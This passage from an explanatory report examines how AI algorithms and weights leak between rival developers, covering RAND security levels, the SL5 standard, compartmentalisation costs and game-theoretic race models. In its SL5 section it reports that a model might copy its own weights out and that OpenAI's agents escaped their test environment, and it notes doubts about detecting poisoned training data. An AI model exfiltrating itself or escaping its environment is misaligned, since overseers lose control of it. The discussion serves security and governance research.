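The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, has written two long scenarios that treat leads very differently. In *AI 2027* (2025), Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's best model, and a Chinese project uses them to speed up its own research. The theft narrows the gap but does not put China in front, largely because the American company has more compute. Later, China is about two months behind, which the Americans treat as a strong reason not to slow down.

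The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, they make an agreement in 2029, halt AI progress in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research becomes transparent. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan spreads power across more companies and countries.

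Plan A thus makes spillover a deliberate policy. If the leader has to publish its methods, a rival has little reason to steal them, and any lead that rests on secret methods disappears. The remaining risk is that a country secretly trains a more capable model during the pause. Gan calculates that this would become easier as the pause went on, because compute keeps growing. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that broke it after two years would need fewer than six.

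The blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions would make an agreement attractive to China, but a leader that cares about relative power has good reason to refuse them. One commenter on the project's announcement objected that transparency would let researchers share ideas freely, so somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would then achieve little. Another commenter replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

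Both scenarios show how informed people think these factors might interact, but their writers chose the outcomes, so neither is evidence of what a theft would really do. Gan's model doesn't provide independent support either, because its lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project.

### Do models with little compute converge on the frontier?

A follower might not have to match the leader's compute if extra compute eventually stops making much difference. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility by comparing frontier models, whose developers increase their compute spending exponentially, with "meek" models, whose developers spend a fixed amount. The meek models still improve, because chips and methods get better for everyone.

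They prove that the two kinds of model converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. The frontier model gets near the limit first and then has little left to gain, so the meek model narrows the gap. On measures without a limit, the gap usually persists or grows. It disappears only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

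The gap between two models can therefore shrink on one measure and not on another. Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong. By that estimate, the leader gets about 7 per cent wrong. If both then increase their effective compute 90-fold, their error rates fall to 5 and 3.5 per cent. The difference has halved, from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but the leader still makes 30 per cent fewer mistakes.

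That advantage matters more in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the whole task. If a model is equally likely to fail at each step, the leader can complete tasks about 40 per cent longer than the follower can with the same chance of success. This percentage does not shrink as both models improve. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours and will eventually notice little difference between the models, while another who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep benefiting from the model with more compute.

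Research on AI itself probably resembles the second engineer's work, since there is no obvious limit to how long or difficult a research project can be. If so, followers with little compute may come very close to the leader in customer service or routine programming but remain behind in the work that determines who builds the next model. Even where they come close, they would not overtake the leader unless they had better methods. But a company can win customers without having the best model, because once two models are good enough for a job, the cheaper one may sell better.

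## What can a leader do about leakage, and would it make the race safer?

A leader can guard its models, tell fewer people about its methods, screen its staff, publish less and restrict who uses its products. Its government can also limit which countries may buy advanced chips. All of these measures help a leader stay ahead, but each covers only some of the routes by which knowledge leaks, and most also slow the leader down.

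| Measure | What it protects | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Finished models | Slower work for anyone who needs the weights |
| Limiting who knows each secret | Unpublished methods | Researchers cannot combine ideas freely |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | Whatever insiders can reach | Lost recruits, and suspicion of innocent people |
| Publishing less | Methods and results | Less outside scrutiny, and less appeal to researchers |
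| Restricting access to products | Outputs that followers could use for distillation | Lost customers |
| Export controls on chips | The leader's advantage in compute | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for rivals to make their own chips |

Export controls limit what a follower can do with leaked technology, though they do not stop the leaks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In November 2026 it also limited Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China has responded partly by investing in its own chip industry, which could eventually make the controls useless.

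### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for security at AI companies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale's five levels correspond to increasingly strong kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
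| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Even level 5 does not promise complete protection. By definition, it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the highest-priority operations.

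AI companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reported a general belief that they were at level 2 or 3. A year later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. Even level 3 is demanding, because it requires defending against insiders. One insider, Linwei Ding, copied Google's files for about a year, and Google found out only months later.

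Nobody seems to claim to have reached level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, wants to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to its work.

### Guarding the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, describes what level 5 might require. The weights would sit in sealed-off sections of a network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and two people would have to approve any critical operation. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy a model.

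Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take about 23 days, and somebody would probably notice in that time. But a page of text describing a training method would take a fraction of a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets.

The limit would also hinder the company's own work. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several data centres infeasible. The chips would need security features that current ones lack and that manufacturers take years to develop. The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out. That looks like a practical concern after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

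A model on a sealed network cannot serve customers over the internet. The 2024 report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A company that sells its best model therefore has to accept some risk, and followers can also distil the model through fraudulent accounts. Keeping the model private would avoid these risks but bring in no revenue. Thiergart and colleagues expect the lost revenue to matter less as AI approaches full automation of AI research, because a model's value will then come increasingly from the research it does for its developer.

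### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard because they are in documents, code, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, including six specific to this kind of knowledge. For example, a spy could read a researcher's screen in a café, or get a proud employee talking at a conference. The experts they consulted were most worried about human sources. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

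The main defence is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that no one person knows them all. At level 2 the company tells only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds formal compartments, with separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of what passes between them. At level 4 the company encrypts each compartment separately, reviews what employees publish and post online, restricts their foreign travel and makes them report certain relationships. It might also set "canary traps", giving different people slightly different false details so that a leaked version reveals its source. At level 5 nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments, all the secret work happens at approved sites, and staff may have to live there.

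Suppose a company divides 200 researchers into ten compartments of 20. A spy in one compartment can then betray only about a tenth of the secrets. But the number of pairs of researchers who can discuss their work falls by about 90 per cent, from 19,900 to 1,900, and some of the lost conversations would have produced new ideas. Leo Szilard blamed compartments for an 18-month delay in the Manhattan Project.

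Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile, though both sides mostly agreed that there was a threat and that strong security would be very expensive. Experts from intelligence considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. A company could protect some assets more strictly than others, for instance by guarding its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

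### What secrecy costs

Strict security makes it harder to recruit. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers had to live in rural North Dakota, they would join a start-up instead. Nevo replied that level 5 would affect only small groups, because most staff don't need to read the full weights of the best model. Nevo's reply is good for weights but weaker for methods, which many more people have to know.

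Vetting creates a similar problem. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and AI Frontiers notes that many of them might not pass a government background check. Some might then work for a follower, as Qian Xuesen did.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing companies have a reason to hide research ideas from competitors, but the public needs openness to hold the companies to account. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about public debate. Anthropic faced this conflict over METR's report, because the cuts kept knowledge from the public as well as from its rivals.

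The historian Alex Wellerstein warns that secrecy regimes tend to outlast the emergency that led to them and to spread to new subjects. In 1946 the US Congress turned wartime atomic secrecy into a permanent law, which covered information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen had worked it out independently. A similar law for AI would be hard to confine to dangerous systems, because developers use largely the same methods to build a military model and a chatbot.

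### Can a company keep a state out?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that companies cannot prevent a state from stealing their models with their current security, and that they could not raise it to level 4 or 5 within a few months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies could not reach level 5 alone, because they lack the government's legal powers and secure sites and have little incentive to pay for it. Each extra layer of security costs more, while most of the benefit goes to society.

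The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic, provided companies start preparing years in advance. But in its draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state. They also doubt that current methods can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with.

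Attackers can also keep trying. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. Suppose a company's defences stop 95 per cent of them, and one state aims 20 at that company. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the defences stop 99 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

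Security can be valuable even if it only delays a theft, because a stolen model goes out of date within months. A company probably can't keep a determined state out forever, but it might keep its newest model safe for that long.

### A smaller lead can make the leader careless

Security helps the leader stay ahead, but that does not necessarily make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which a larger lead does reduce the danger. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

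A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the follower will cut its precautions and win.

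To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.6. The follower would then need a safety level below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower no longer gains by competing. The leader wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, if the lead is $\Delta$, the winner's safety is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

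up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

A theft that halved the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. If the theft also made the teams as hostile as possible, the chance would be 85 per cent. A theft that erased the lead would make disaster certain. These figures are only illustrations, and the model is harsh because the teams cannot wait, make an agreement or learn to build AI more safely.

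Spies can also find out how far a rival has got, which is dangerous too in this model. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

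In later models, information about rivals' capabilities is less harmful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they turn out to be far apart, or cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. On balance, sharing this information made the race safer unless even a small lead was very likely to decide it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a safe pace. Spying that only reveals a rival's progress might therefore do some good, even if copying the rival's work does harm.

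### A follower that is losing can be more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower gives up once it has nothing to gain from competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens if it gambles instead. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology, and a disaster harms both. At any time, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

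In one of their examples, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and deploying the version one step below carries a 1 per cent risk. The best version that a follower one step behind can build is only as powerful as the leader's second best, so the follower has to accept an 11 per cent risk to deploy it. If the follower catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent risk.

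Whether the follower gambles depends on how much it fears losing and how good its chances are. In a simplified, one-shot version of the choice, suppose the leader is about to win. If the follower deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster costs it 1 and losing costs it $e$, deploying is worthwhile when

$$0.11 + 0.59e < e$$

which means when enmity is above about 0.27. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, enmity has to be above about 0.69.

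Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race is safer than an uneven one if the rivals are very hostile and the follower is capable enough to have a real chance. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does better to wait than to deploy the technology. In these cases, catching up makes the race more dangerous because the follower then starts to deploy.

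*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the idea of a reckless follower. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so one side's recklessness could spread to the other. People playing a game may not behave as governments or companies do, but the result shows that a follower will not necessarily give up.

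The two models therefore give different results for espionage. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a theft that narrows the lead never makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theft can reduce the danger if it turns a desperate follower into an equal, but increases the danger if it turns a hopeless follower into a serious competitor. Stafford and colleagues also considered a world where great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. They thought risk might rise dramatically as weak followers became capable, and that a state with a temporary lead would be tempted to use it before losing it.

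Stolen weights do not fit the more hopeful case well. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state that catches up also understands the technology better and can therefore deploy it more safely. A follower that steals a model gets its capabilities without the leader's experience of how it fails. It might then compete as an equal while deploying the model no more safely than a follower would.

### Does the threat of theft weaken the case for racing?

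Some people argue that the United States should race to build AI as capable as humans in every field before China does, because the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this advantage would probably require a large lead, which is hard to keep if rivals can steal the leader's models. They model the choice as a game between two countries, using numbers only to rank the outcomes for one country.

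| What the two countries do | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' values, a country does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. The revised values remove the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, so restraint on both sides could be stable. Theft is only one reason the philosophers reduce the 4 to a 3. They also think that no single improvement in AI may be decisive, and that rivals might sabotage a leader or attack its data centres. They lower the value of both countries racing because a race would increase the risk of a catastrophe.

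A country worried about theft could improve its security, but the strongest measures take years to build, and companies in a race would have to slow down to adopt them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do accept that AI companies may become much harder to steal from, perhaps with help from AI itself. Even with the revised values, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since 1 is better than 0. The two philosophers reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do the same.

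Very good security could increase the risk of war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a scenario in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This works only if security is strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, countries could threaten only missile strikes, which would be far more likely to start a war.

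The prospect of theft is a good argument against racing for world domination, because a rival might steal the crucial model just before the leader could use it. It is a weaker argument against racing for an ordinary lead, since a leader with far more compute could lose a model to spies and regain its lead within months.

### Theft in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. It describes the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events across the games.

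Late in the game, one alliance surprisingly often had the best AI research while the other had the best hackers. A successful theft in the final turn could change the race at once and often made the situation less stable. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Companies often neglected safety in private despite talking about it publicly. The facilitators almost always gave a team the option to delay its most powerful AI because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

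The game's rules probably explain part of this. Every team has a score for "cyber power", and the success of secret research often depends on hacking or defending against it. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the study, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 runs. Most of the groups included people who worked on AI or were training to. The games are better evidence of what such people expect from a race than of what governments would do. Still, they suggest that players who know about the dangers of a race may steal anyway and may refuse to slow down.

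### Knowledge the leader may want to share

If a follower's AI could cause a disaster that harmed everyone, the leader would benefit from the follower knowing how to prevent it. Google and OpenAI both shared such knowledge when they described their 2026 failures.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue for a shared stock of safety research, even if some companies use it without contributing. In their games, some teams reached the final stage without safety research that others had already done, and had little time left to adapt it to a different system. They conclude that sharing cannot wait until the last moment. But some safety research also reveals how to make models more capable. A leader cannot share that research without leaking capability insights too, so companies may withhold it.

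Sharing safety methods can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity between rivals is fairly low, they avoid deploying their most powerful versions if each attempt carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but always deploy them if the risk is below about 17 per cent. A shared method that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both sides would start taking a risk they had previously refused. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait until they can offer a large improvement, or work on making weaker versions safer.

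Very hostile rivals may deploy their most powerful systems even when the risk is high, and if they do, any improvement in safety helps. A leader may therefore have the best reason to share safety knowledge with the rival it trusts least, although sharing with that rival would also be the hardest to defend politically.

A leader could also offer to share other discoveries if the follower gives up one dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and find that under some conditions both sides do better by keeping to it, so it needs no outside enforcement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons.

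Leaders have a more selfish reason to share what they know about security. A spy who cannot break into the leading company may be able to go to a less careful competitor and steal a model that is only a few months older. Better security at that competitor would protect much of the leader's advantage too.
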